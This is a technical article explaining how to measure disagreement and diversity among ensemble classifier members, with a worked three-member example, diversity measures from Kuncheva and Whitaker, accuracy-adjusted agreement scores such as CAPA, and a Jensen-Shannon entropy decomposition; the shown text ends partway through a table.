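# Measuring Disagreement Between Ensemble Members, Input by Input

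## What an ensemble is and how its members' predictions are combined

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of trained models, called its members, that work on the same task, together with a rule that combines their predictions into one. Examples include a random forest, which pools many decision trees, and a group of neural networks. People build ensembles because the combined prediction is often more accurate than that of any single member. Dietterich (1997), in *Machine-Learning Research*, credits Hansen and Salamon with the point that an ensemble can be more accurate than its members only if they disagree with one another.

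Two ensemble members that each err on 10% of inputs may fail on exactly the same inputs or on entirely different ones, and you can only tell which by comparing their predictions input by input.

### Predicted probabilities and two kinds of loss

A classifier sorts inputs, such as images, into a fixed list of classes. For each input, a neural network first computes one number per class, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, which are positive and sum to 1:

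$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, and the model's confidence is that probability. The true-class probability is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The two are equal when the prediction is right but can differ widely when it is wrong. For example, a model can have a confidence of 0.98 and a true-class probability of 0.01.

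The simplest way to score a prediction is the 0/1 loss, which is 1 if the predicted label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Its average over a test set (labelled inputs that training did not use) is the error rate. This loss does not depend on the predicted probabilities, so a wrong label predicted with probability 0.40 has the same loss as one predicted with probability 0.98.

Log loss, also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class. A probability of 0.98 gives a loss of 0.02, one of 0.30 gives 1.20, and one of 0.01 gives 4.61. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A single prediction at 0.01 therefore adds about as much to the total loss as 230 predictions at 0.98. Log loss is also a proper scoring rule. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) explains that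 only predictions that match the true underlying probabilities minimise it. Exaggerating a model's confidence therefore does not lower its loss on average.

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of its predictions at 0.9 confidence are correct. Modern deep networks are typically overconfident, which means they are right less often than their confidence implies. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that a model that is 95% confident in an incorrect class gives people false assurance, and they may never question its output. A model is confidently wrong on an input if it gives a wrong label a probability of at least 0.9.

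### Where different members come from

Training the same network twice on the same data produces two different models if the starting weights differ. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) use this fact in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. To build a deep ensemble, they start several networks from different random weights, train each one independently on the full training set in a random order, and average the networks' predicted probabilities. They recommend five networks by default.

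An older method, bagging, gives each member a random resample of the training data instead. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it made their networks worse. A resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples, and deep networks do better with more data. With random starting weights, members can all train on the full data and still differ, because training has many possible end points and different starts tend to lead to different ones.

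Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles as the gold standard among methods for estimating a network's uncertainty, although training and running several full networks takes a lot of computation. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a recent astronomical application, still follows the original method closely. It averages the probabilities from image classifiers that share an architecture but start with different random weights. Members can also have different architectures or receive different kinds of input, such as the sound and the picture of the same video.

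### Three rules for combining predictions

Majority vote uses only the predicted labels and outputs the one that most members choose. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) requires a strict majority, meaning more than half the votes, and otherwise returns no decision. Most software accepts the label with the most votes, so it needs a way to break ties. A test in Debian's *test_voting.py* checks that scikit-learn's *VotingClassifier*, a standard Python tool, chooses the tied class that comes first in the numbering.

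Probability averaging takes the mean of the members' probabilities for each class and predicts the class with the highest mean. With $M$ members, and $p_k^{(m)}$ for the probability that member $m$ gives to class $k$, the ensemble's probability is

$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}$$

If every member puts all its probability on one class, this mean equals the share of votes, and the two rules agree. Random forests come close to this case. Several widely used libraries average the trees' probabilities, although the original method counts votes, and *Optimized Sequential Testing for Binary Ensemble Classifiers* (2026) found in experiments that the substitution can be ignored in practice.

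When members are less certain, voting and averaging can give different answers, and averaging isn't always the better rule. Suppose there are two classes, two members give the correct label a probability of 0.55, and the third gives it 0.02. The correct label wins the vote two to one, but its mean probability is only 0.37, so averaging picks the wrong label. One overconfident member has outweighed two hesitant ones, which is presumably why the documentation of mlxtend's *EnsembleVoteClassifier* recommends averaging only for well-calibrated classifiers.

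The last rule averages the logits and applies the softmax afterwards. Since $\ln p_k$ equals $z_k$ minus a term that is the same for every class, averaging logits amounts to averaging the logarithms of the probabilities. The result is the normalised geometric mean, as Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, point out:

$$\tilde p_k \propto \left(\prod_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}\right)^{1/M}$$

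A geometric mean approaches zero when any one of its factors does, so a single member that gives a class almost no probability can nearly rule it out, even if the other members give it a high probability.

Researchers use both kinds of averaging and have not settled which is better. *HEDGE* (2026), which describes a system that combines five detectors of AI-generated images, gives one argument for averaging logits, which is that the softmax squeezes large differences between logits into probabilities close to 1. With two classes, probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 look nearly the same, but the gaps between the underlying logits are 6.9 and 11.5. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, Burenko and Vetrov (2026) compared the two rules on a small set of audio-visual clips, with some members trained on sound and others on video. Averaging logits was more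 accurate at every ensemble size from two to eight. Calibrating the members before averaging their probabilities removed part of the difference, which suggests that miscalibration caused some of it. This is weak evidence about ordinary deep ensembles because it comes from one dataset with unusually mismatched members. Wood and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the geometric mean did better or worse than the plain mean depending on the circumstances.

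There is a more general reason to take both probability averaging and logit averaging seriously. In *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a family of means indexed by a number $r$, where $r=1$ is probability averaging and $r=0$ is logit averaging. They proved that only values of $r$ from 0 to 1 ensure a systematic improvement over the members' average log loss, and gave counterexamples outside that range. The best member on a given input can still do better than the ensemble.

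### Identical members and independent errors

If an ensemble has three members that are exact copies, and each errs on 10% of inputs, every vote is unanimous. Averaging their probabilities or logits gives the same values as a single member. The ensemble therefore also errs on 10% of inputs, but uses three times as much computation as one member.

Now suppose instead that their errors are independent, so that knowing one member is wrong reveals nothing about the others. The vote fails only when at least two members are wrong. Exactly two are wrong with probability $3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 = 0.027$, and all three with probability $0.1^3 = 0.001$. The total is 2.8%, a little over a quarter of each member's error rate. Five such members would get it down to about 0.9%. (With more than two classes even these figures are slightly pessimistic, because two members that are both wrong may choose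 different wrong labels and leave the correct one in a tie.)

If three independent members each have error rate $p$, their majority vote has error rate $3p^2 - 2p^3$. This is lower than $p$ when $p$ is under one half and higher when $p$ is over one half, so voting increases the error rate when members are usually wrong.

For a majority vote, the independence of the members' errors matters as much as their accuracy. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that when errors are correlated, the vote can do worse than its average member, though its error rate is never more than twice the members' average. For example, if three members each get 10 of 100 inputs wrong, and each input that any member gets wrong is missed by exactly two of them, the vote gets 15 inputs wrong.

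The errors of real ensemble members are rarely close to independent, because an input that is hard for one model is often hard for the others. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI*, trained six quite different architectures to sort brain scans into four classes. Their test accuracies were between 94.5% and 95.6%. If their errors had been independent, a vote among them would have been nearly perfect, but no ensemble outperformed the best single model.

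### Ten inputs and three members

The following invented example is small enough to work through by hand. Members A, B and C classify ten inputs into four classes. Each bracket below lists the probability of the true class, then those of the wrong classes b, c and d. On inputs 1–5, every member gives the true class 0.98 and splits the remaining 0.02 evenly among the other three.

| Input | Member A | Member B | Member C | Majority vote | Mean probabilities |
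|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | true class 0.98 | true class 0.98 | true class 0.98 | right | true class 0.98: right |
| 6 | (0.90, 0.05, 0.025, 0.025) | (0.90, 0.05, 0.025, 0.025) | (0.01, 0.98, 0.005, 0.005) | right | (0.603, 0.360, 0.018, 0.018): right |
| 7 | (0.01, 0.98, 0.005, 0.005) | (0.01, 0.98, 0.005, 0.005) | (0.01, 0.98, 0.005, 0.005) | wrong | (0.01, 0.98, 0.005, 0.005): wrong |
| 8 | (0.01, 0.98, 0.005, 0.005) | (0.01, 0.98, 0.005, 0.005) | (0.90, 0.05, 0.025, 0.025) | wrong | (0.307, 0.670, 0.012, 0.012): wrong |
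| 9 | (0.30, 0.40, 0.15, 0.15) | (0.30, 0.15, 0.40, 0.15) | (0.30, 0.15, 0.15, 0.40) | wrong (tie of b, c, d) | (0.300, 0.233, 0.233, 0.233): right |
| 10 | (0.55, 0.35, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.55, 0.35, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.40, 0.50, 0.05, 0.05) | right | (0.50, 0.40, 0.05, 0.05): right |

Members A and B are each wrong on inputs 7, 8 and 9, an error rate of 30%. C is wrong on inputs 6, 7, 9 and 10, an error rate of 40%. Their average error rate is one third.

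The majority vote is wrong on inputs 7, 8 and 9, an error rate of 30%. This is lower than the average member's error rate and equal to that of A and of B. A and B choose the same label on every input except 9, so they outvote C whenever it differs from them. This corrects C's mistakes on inputs 6 and 10, but C is also outvoted on input 8, where it is the only member that is right.

Probability averaging is wrong only on inputs 7 and 8, an error rate of 20%, which is better than any member's. Its whole advantage over the vote comes from input 9, where every member is wrong. Because no member predicts the true class there, a rule that uses only predicted labels cannot arrive at it, however it breaks the tie. But the true class is each member's second choice, at 0.30, and the members' first choices are all different. The true class therefore averages 0.30, while each wrong class gets 0.40 from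 one member and 0.15 from each of the other two, an average of 0.233, so the ensemble is right. *Challenges in Discriminating Profanity from Hate Speech* (2018) describes this general property of the mean, which counts a classifier's support for the true class even when the classifier predicts another class.

Averaging corrects the members' errors here only because they are wrong in different ways. If all three had put their 0.40 on class b, the mean would have been 0.40 for b and 0.30 for the true class, and averaging would have failed along with the vote. The members also have to be unsure. On input 8, A and B each put 0.98 on the same wrong class, and C's 0.90 for the true class is not enough to change the ensemble's label.

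Averaging logits produces the same labels as averaging probabilities on all ten inputs, so its error rate is also 20%. The probabilities differ, most of all on input 8. There the plain mean gives the true class 0.307 and the geometric mean gives it only 0.105, because A and B each assign it 0.01, and such low values pull the geometric mean down more than the plain mean.

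## Counting how often members predict different labels

The simplest way to compare two ensemble members is to run both on the same inputs and count how often their predicted labels differ. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, used this count to compare neural networks. It extends to larger ensembles by taking the members two at a time. An ensemble of $M$ members contains $M(M-1)/2$ pairs, and its per-input disagreement on an input $x$ is the share of those pairs whose labels differ:

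$$d(x)=\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_i(x)\neq \hat y_j(x)\right]$$

Here $\hat y_i(x)$ is the label that member $i$ predicts, and the bracket is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. The disagreement rate is the mean of $d(x)$ over a test set. Computing a rate for each pair and then averaging over pairs gives the same number.

In the ten-input example, A and B predict different labels only on input 9, so they disagree on 10% of inputs. C differs from both of them on inputs 6, 8, 9 and 10, so the pairs A–C and B–C each disagree on 40%. The ensemble's disagreement rate is the mean of the three pairwise rates, 30%.

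With three members, $d(x)$ can only be 0 (all labels match), 2/3 (two against one) or 1 (all three differ), so no single input has a disagreement of 30%. Here, $d(x)$ is 0 for inputs 1–5 and 7, 2/3 for inputs 6, 8 and 10, and 1 for input 9. An ensemble with three inputs at 1 and seven at 0 would also have a rate of 30%, but no two-to-one votes.

Even the per-input values don't show which members are right. Disagreement is 0 on input 1, where every member is right, and also on input 7, where every member gives the same wrong label a probability of 0.98. It is 2/3 on input 6, where the outvoted member is wrong, and on input 8, where only the outvoted member is right. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise criticize pairwise disagreement for counting every difference equally, whether or not it helps the ensemble.

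The scale also depends on ensemble size. With two classes, the most even split gives the maximum value, which is 2/3 for three members and 0.6 for five, and approaches 1/2 as the ensemble grows. A per-input value of 0.6 is the maximum for five members but impossible for three.

Vote entropy is another measure that needs only the predicted labels. If $n_c$ members choose class $c$, it is

$$H(x)=-\sum_c \frac{n_c}{M}\ln\frac{n_c}{M}$$

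where classes without votes contribute nothing. It is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.64 for a two-to-one split and 1.10 when three members choose three different labels. For three members it ranks inputs in the same order as pairwise disagreement.

### Marking each prediction right or wrong first

Neither of these measures requires the correct labels, so both work on unlabelled inputs. Much of the older research on ensembles instead marked each prediction 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then compared the marks. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, call these marks "oracle" outputs because producing them requires knowing the correct labels.

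Across the ten inputs, A and B always have the same mark, and C's mark differs from theirs on inputs 6, 8 and 10. The oracle rate is therefore 0% for A and B and 30% for each pair that includes C, which gives a mean of 20% instead of 30%.

The missing ten points all come from input 9, where the three members predict three different wrong labels. An oracle measure records all three as zeros, which hides the difference between them. That difference is why probability averaging beat the majority vote on input 9, the only input where it did. The measure also makes A and B look like exact copies.

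With two classes, the label-based and oracle rates are equal, because two members that are both wrong must have predicted the same label. With more classes, a pair's label-based rate exceeds its oracle rate by the share of inputs on which both members are wrong but predict different labels.

### Ten measures built from the same marks

Kuncheva and Whitaker compared ten measures of diversity, all computed from oracle marks. Four of them compare members in pairs, using four counts. $N^{11}$ is the number of inputs on which both members are right, $N^{00}$ is the number on which both are wrong, and $N^{10}$ and $N^{01}$ are the numbers on which only the first or only the second is right. For A and C, these counts are 5, 2, 2 and 1. The other six measures use $r_x$, the number of members that are right on input $x$.

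In the table below, $N$ is the number of inputs, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the accuracies of a pair, $\bar a$ is the members' average accuracy, $D$ is the mean oracle disagreement, $F$ is the mean double fault, and $f_i$ is the share of inputs on which exactly $i$ members are wrong. The values are for members A, B and C, and those from formulas that describe a pair are averaged over all pairs.

| Measure | Formula | Value | More diverse when |
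|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | $(N^{10}+N^{01})/N$ | 0.20 | higher |
| Double fault | $N^{00}/N$ | 0.23 | lower |
| Q statistic | $\dfrac{N^{11}N^{00}-N^{10}N^{01}}{N^{11}N^{00}+N^{10}N^{01}}$ | 0.78 | lower |
| Correlation $\rho$ | $\dfrac{N^{11}N^{00}-N^{10}N^{01}}{N^2\sqrt{a_1(1-a_1)a_2(1-a_2)}}$ | 0.57 | lower |
| Entropy of the right/wrong votes | $\dfrac{1}{N}\sum_x \dfrac{\min(r_x,\,M-r_x)}{M-\lceil M/2\rceil}$ | 0.30 | higher |
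| Kohavi-Wolpert variance | $\dfrac{1}{NM^2}\sum_x r_x(M-r_x)$ | 0.067 | higher |
| Interrater agreement $\kappa$ | $1-\dfrac{D}{2\bar a(1-\bar a)}$ | 0.55 | lower |
| Difficulty $\theta$ | variance of $r_x/M$ over the inputs | 0.16 | lower |
| Generalised diversity | $1-F/(1-\bar a)$ | 0.30 | higher |
| Coincident failure diversity | $\dfrac{1}{1-f_0}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\dfrac{M-i}{M-1}f_i$ | 0.50 | higher |

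Some of these need a word of explanation. The Q statistic and the correlation are both 0, on average, for members whose errors are independent, and both are 1 for A and B, whose marks are identical. The "entropy" in the table contains no logarithm. It measures how close each input comes to an even split between right and wrong members. Difficulty is high when the members find the same inputs easy and the same inputs hard. Coincident failure diversity looks only at inputs that at least one member gets wrong, and it reaches 1 when no input defeats more than one member. (If no member is ever wrong, its value is 0 by definition.)

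The list also includes two measures that rank ensembles of the same size identically. The Kohavi-Wolpert variance is the mean disagreement multiplied by $(M-1)/2M$, which is one third for three members.

Several of the measures keep the same value if every right mark becomes wrong and every wrong mark becomes right, so they are limited as indicators of accuracy. Kuncheva and Whitaker give an example in which two members are always right and a third is always wrong. The entropy measure is at its maximum of 1, and the majority vote is always right. If a copy of the bad member replaces one of the good ones, the measure is still 1, but the vote is always wrong.

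### Do the measures predict how well a vote works?

Kuncheva and Whitaker ran four experiments to find out, and the answer got worse as the data became more realistic. They began with artificial marks for 1,000 inputs and ensembles of three, five or nine members, each about 60% or 70% accurate, with roughly the same dependence between every pair. All ten measures tracked the vote's improvement over the best member almost perfectly, with rank correlations of at least 0.94 in absolute value. (A rank correlation compares two orderings, and is 1 or −1 when they match or reverse exactly.)

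They then listed all 563 ways in which three members can each be right on exactly 18 of 30 inputs. The pairs within an ensemble could now differ in their dependence, and the measures' correlation with the vote's accuracy fell to about 0.5 for nine of them and 0.74 for coincident failure diversity. In one of these ensembles, the members disagree on 51% of inputs and their errors have a slightly negative average correlation. The vote is right on only 57% of inputs, although each member is right on 60% and a vote of independent members would have been right on 65%. However, each measure had a threshold beyond which the vote always beat the members.

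The remaining experiments used trained classifiers. On a breast cancer dataset of 569 patients, Kuncheva and Whitaker divided ten features among three simple classifiers in every way that fit two chosen size patterns, producing 14,700 ensembles. The correlations between the measures and the vote's improvement over its best member were between 0.17 and 0.38. With ensembles of nine members on speech sounds and on an artificial dataset, the average correlation between diversity and accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.30. Double fault had a correlation of 0.95 in one setting, but it counts errors, so it tends to fall whenever the members become more accurate, even if they don't become more different.

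They concluded that wanting diverse members makes sense, but that nobody had yet found a way to measure diversity that helps build better ensembles. For anyone who had to choose a measure, they recommended the Q statistic, mostly because it is easy to calculate and interpret. Their evidence is limited because the ensembles were small and the classifiers simple. On the breast cancer data, the vote also barely improved on the ensemble's best member, so there was little improvement to predict.

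Pairwise measures don't capture how often a majority of members is wrong on the same input, so they can fail to distinguish ensembles with different error rates even when nothing is wrong with the data. Suppose three members sort ten inputs into two classes, and each is wrong on two of them. In one ensemble, all three miss the same input, and each also misses one input that the other two get right, so the vote is wrong once. In another ensemble, each of the three possible pairs misses a different input together, so the vote is wrong three times. Any pair from either ensemble is right together on seven inputs, wrong together on one and split on two. Every pairwise measure in the table therefore has the same value for both ensembles, including an oracle disagreement of 20%, but the vote's error rate is 10% in the first and 30% in the second. Coincident failure diversity does distinguish them,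 with values of 0.75 and 0.50.

Tang, Suganthan and Yao (2006), in *An analysis of diversity measures*, showed algebraically why so many measures fail in the same way. They studied disagreement, double fault, Kohavi-Wolpert variance, interrater agreement, generalised diversity and difficulty. Each one depends only on the average accuracy and on a single sum, $\sum_x w_x^2$, where $w_x=M-r_x$ is the number of members that are wrong on input $x$. For disagreement the formula is

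$$D=\frac{2M(1-\bar a)}{M-1}-\frac{2}{NM(M-1)}\sum_x w_x^2$$

In the example above the sum is 12 for both ensembles. One has $9+1+1+1$ and the other $4+4+4$.

For a fixed average accuracy, these measures reach their maximum when the same number of members misclassify each input. A, B and C make ten errors in total on ten inputs, so the ideal arrangement would be one error per input, and the majority vote would then never be wrong. Tang and colleagues connect this to the margin, which is the share of right votes on an input minus the share of wrong ones. The most even arrangement also makes the smallest margin as large as possible, and theory links large margins on the training data to good performance on new data. But an exactly even arrangement is usually impossible, because the number of errors per input, $M(1-\bar a)$, would have to be a whole number. When the arrangement is not exactly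 even, an ensemble can score higher on diversity than another and still have a smaller minimum margin.

They also used the measures to choose ensemble members. For each of 11 two-class datasets, they trained 300 support vector machines, a standard kind of classifier, and started with the one that had the lowest training error. They added 149 more, one at a time, each time choosing the candidate that most increased the measured diversity. Over 100 random splits of each dataset, the resulting votes beat a single classifier on only two datasets. On heart disease data, the error rate was 26.2% when selecting by disagreement and 16.5% when selecting by double fault, compared with 16.4% for the single classifier.

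This is good evidence against choosing members by raw disagreement, which rewards candidates for being wrong where the others are right, but weaker evidence against diversity in general. Tang and colleagues did not include a vote among 150 randomly chosen members, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from the selection. They still considered the measures good enough for generating varied candidates and visualising an ensemble.

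### Combining correlation with accuracy

In *A Diversity-aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy*, Lim and Durrant (2020) agreed that a diversity measure alone is a poor predictor of a vote's accuracy. But they found that the error correlation $\rho$ predicts it well when a suitable model combines $\rho$ with the members' average accuracy.

Their model treats the votes on an input as draws from an urn. Black balls stand for right votes and white balls for wrong ones, and the initial share of black balls is the average accuracy $\bar a$. After each draw, the ball goes back into the urn together with some extra balls of the same colour, so one right vote makes the next more likely to be right. The number of extra balls, as a fraction of the urn's original contents, is

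$$\psi=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between pairs. If $\rho$ is 0, there are no extra balls and the votes are independent. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the first draw all but decides the rest. The predicted accuracy of the vote is the probability that more than half the draws are black, with half credit for ties.

Lim and Durrant tested this on artificial data and on six real two-class tasks, including telling handwritten sevens from nines and favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The members were linear classifiers trained on random subsets or random combinations of the features, and random forests. On the real tasks, with ensembles of up to 100 members, the largest gap between predicted and actual accuracy was under 2 percentage points in most settings and 4.6 points in the worst. Large errors mostly occurred when each member used very few features.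 The Q statistic gave worse predictions in the same model, which counts against Kuncheva and Whitaker's recommendation for this purpose.

The two papers contradict each other less than they seem to. The accuracy of a vote depends on how often whole groups of members fail together. Pairwise correlations can't determine this, so the urn model relies on an assumption, which can be wrong. For the two small ensembles above, which both have an average accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.375, the model predicts an error rate of 17%, but the true rates are 10% and 30%. The model presumably worked well in Lim and Durrant's tests because one random procedure produced all the members of each ensemble, which makes odd patterns of shared failure unlikely. Lim and Durrant also estimated the correlation and the accuracy on labelled data that the members had not trained on. Someone with such data can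 measure the vote's accuracy directly, so the model is most useful for predicting the accuracy with more or fewer members.

### Why raw rates do not compare across accuracies

A disagreement rate is hard to interpret without the members' accuracies. Two members can only disagree on an input if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. It is also at least the difference between those error rates. A rate of 2% is therefore the maximum for two members that are each 99% accurate, while two members that are each 60% accurate would have to make almost all the same mistakes to disagree that rarely.

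To get a baseline, Fort and colleagues derive the rate that independent errors would produce. Let the two members have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ on a task with $C$ classes. There are four cases:

- Both are right, with probability $a_1a_2$. Their labels must match.
- Only the first is right, with probability $a_1(1-a_2)$. Their labels must differ.
- Only the second is right, with probability $(1-a_1)a_2$. Their labels must differ.
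- Both are wrong, with probability $(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$. If each picks evenly among the $C-1$ wrong labels, they match with probability $1/(C-1)$ and differ with probability $(C-2)/(C-1)$.

Adding up the ways to differ gives

$$d_{\text{ind}}=a_1(1-a_2)+(1-a_1)a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

For two 90%-accurate members and ten classes this is $0.09+0.09+0.01\times\tfrac{8}{9}=0.189$, or 18.9% of inputs.

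Fort and colleagues call this the best case and draw it as an upper limit in their plots. It is a useful reference, but it isn't the maximum. If the two members never err on the same input, they disagree on every input that either gets wrong, which is 20%. The gap is much wider for weaker members:

| Accuracy of both members | Rate with independent errors (ten classes) | Rate with errors on disjoint inputs |
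|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62.2% | 80% |
| 90% | 18.9% | 20% |
| 99% | 1.99% | 2% |

Independence in this formula also requires more than separate training. It assumes that every input is equally hard, but real test sets mix easy and hard ones. Suppose that members are always right on half the inputs and wrong 20% of the time on the other half, with independent errors on each input. They are still 90% accurate, but two members are now both wrong on 2% of inputs instead of 1%, and with ten classes their disagreement rate falls from 18.9% to 17.8%. The rate falls further if some wrong labels are more common than others. If most errors on pictures of cats are "dog", for example, two members that are both wrong will often match. A rate below the baseline therefore does not prove that the members have learned the same faulty rule, because some inputs may simply be harder for all of them.

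With the four classes of the running example, the formula gives 48% for A and B and 54% for each pair that includes C, a mean of 52%. The actual rates are 10% for A and B and 40% for each pair that includes C, a mean of 30%. Compared with the formula's rates, A and B look very alike, and C looks fairly different from both.

### Adjusting for accuracy

One remedy is to divide the disagreement rate by an error rate. In their plots of diversity against accuracy, Fort and colleagues compare many networks with one reference network and divide each disagreement rate by the non-reference network's error rate. This removes much of the effect of accuracy, but not all of it. With independent errors and ten classes, the ratio is 1.89 for two 90%-accurate members and 1.56 for two 60%-accurate ones. The ratio also depends on which member's error rate is used. The 40% disagreement between A and C becomes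 1.33 when divided by A's error rate and 1.00 when divided by C's. For a whole ensemble, the ratio of disagreement to average error is directly related to how much voting can improve accuracy, as discussed later.

Another remedy is chance-corrected agreement. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}=1-\frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{expected disagreement}}$$

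A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 when members agree completely, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for comparing two human raters, has the same form. The score's meaning depends on how chance agreement is defined.

The usual version of kappa for labels calculates chance agreement from how often each member predicts each class, ignoring accuracy. Two 90%-accurate members with independent errors on ten equally common classes agree on 81.1% of inputs. Matching class frequencies alone would produce 10% agreement, so kappa is 0.79. It is this high only because both members are usually right, so it can make members with independent errors look very similar.

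Error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced for comparing image classifiers with people, avoids this by applying kappa to right/wrong marks. Its chance term is $a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$, so independent errors score 0 at any accuracy. But because the marks don't record which label was predicted, two different wrong labels count as agreement. Members A and B score a perfect 1 even though they predict different wrong labels on input 9, and A and C score 0.35.

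Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, change both parts of the calculation. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement or CAPA, is for comparing language models on multiple-choice questions, and they also give a version for ordinary classification. With $p_1(k)$ and $p_2(k)$ for the probabilities that two members give to class $k$, the observed agreement is

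$$c_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_x\sum_k p_1(k)\,p_2(k)$$

This is how often the two would match if each drew its label at random from its own probabilities. The chance term uses each member's average true-class probability, $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong classes:

$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{C-1}$$

If only labels are available, each predicted label gets a probability of 1. The average true-class probabilities then become accuracies, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ equals one minus the independence rate of Fort and colleagues. CAPA is then one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to that rate, which gives $1-0.10/0.48=0.79$ for A and B and $1-0.40/0.54=0.26$ for A and C. For the whole ensemble, Goel and colleagues average the observed and expected terms over pairs before taking the ratio, which gives $1-0.30/0.52=0.42$.

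The label version suits this section because it counts input 9 as a disagreement and accounts for the members' accuracy. In the probability version, a low score can come from members that are unsure as well as from members that differ. On input 10, for example, A and B both predict 0.55, 0.35, 0.05 and 0.05, yet their observed agreement is only 0.43, because two random draws from those probabilities often differ.

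Scores still depend on accuracy after any correction of this kind. When CAPA is computed from predicted labels with ten classes, two 90%-accurate members whose errors never overlap score −0.06, so accurate members can score only slightly below zero. Unequal accuracies also lower the maximum score. If one member is 95% accurate and the other 70%, one must be right and the other wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs, and error consistency cannot exceed 0.22 even if the weaker member repeats every error of the stronger one.

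Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that error consistency is undefined for two perfect classifiers and is 0 whenever exactly one is perfect, regardless of the other. They interpret it for equally accurate classifiers by supposing that one copies the other's right or wrong response with some probability and otherwise responds independently. Error consistency then equals the probability of copying. This value describes how much the classifiers' right and wrong responses overlap, but copying need not be the cause.

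The estimates are also noisy, because accurate members make few errors to base them on. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true value of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 inputs, and wider for classifiers that were nearly always right. When they reanalysed published comparisons of vision models with people, many reported differences between models were not statistically significant. They recommend a bootstrap, which draws $N$ inputs from the test set with replacement, recomputes the measure, and repeats this many times to see how much the result varies. This also works for a plain disagreement rate, provided that each draw keeps all members' predictions on an input together.

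## Comparing the probabilities that members assign

Inputs 6 and 10 of the running example have the same per-input disagreement, 2/3, because A and B outvote C on both, but the members' probabilities differ far more on input 6. There, A and B give the true class 0.90, while C gives it 0.01. On input 10, A and B give it 0.55 and C gives it 0.40, and moving slightly more than 0.05 of C's probability from class b to the true class would make the vote unanimous. A count of labels changes only when some member's top class changes, as *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) points out, so distinguishing these two inputs requires comparing the probabilities themselves.

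### Splitting the entropy of the averaged prediction

The usual way to do this starts from entropy, which measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the $C$ classes:

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln C$, when every class has the same probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so the maximum for four classes is 1.39 nats.

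An averaged prediction can have high entropy because every member is unsure, or because the members are sure of different things. Jensen-Shannon disagreement isolates the effect of the differences by subtracting the members' average entropy from the entropy of their average:

$$\mathrm{JS}(x)=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H\big(p^{(m)}\big)$$

To see why this measures conflict, write out $H(\bar p)$ and replace the $\bar p_k$ outside the logarithm with the mean that defines it:

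$$H(\bar p)=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k p_k^{(m)}\ln\bar p_k$$

Since $\ln\bar p_k=\ln p_k^{(m)}-\ln\big(p_k^{(m)}/\bar p_k\big)$, the sum splits in two:

$$H(\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H\big(p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{doubt inside members}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k p_k^{(m)}\ln\frac{p_k^{(m)}}{\bar p_k}}_{\text{conflict between members}}$$

For each member, the inner sum of the conflict term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of that member's prediction from the average. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is 0 only if the two predictions are identical. Jensen-Shannon disagreement is therefore 0 only when all members assign the same probabilities. It also can't exceed $\ln M$, because $\bar p_k$ is at least $p_k^{(m)}/M$. For three members the limit is 1.10 nats, reached when each member is certain of a different class.

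| Input | Per-input disagreement | Entropy of the average | Doubt inside members | Jensen-Shannon disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.38 | 1.30 | 0.08 |
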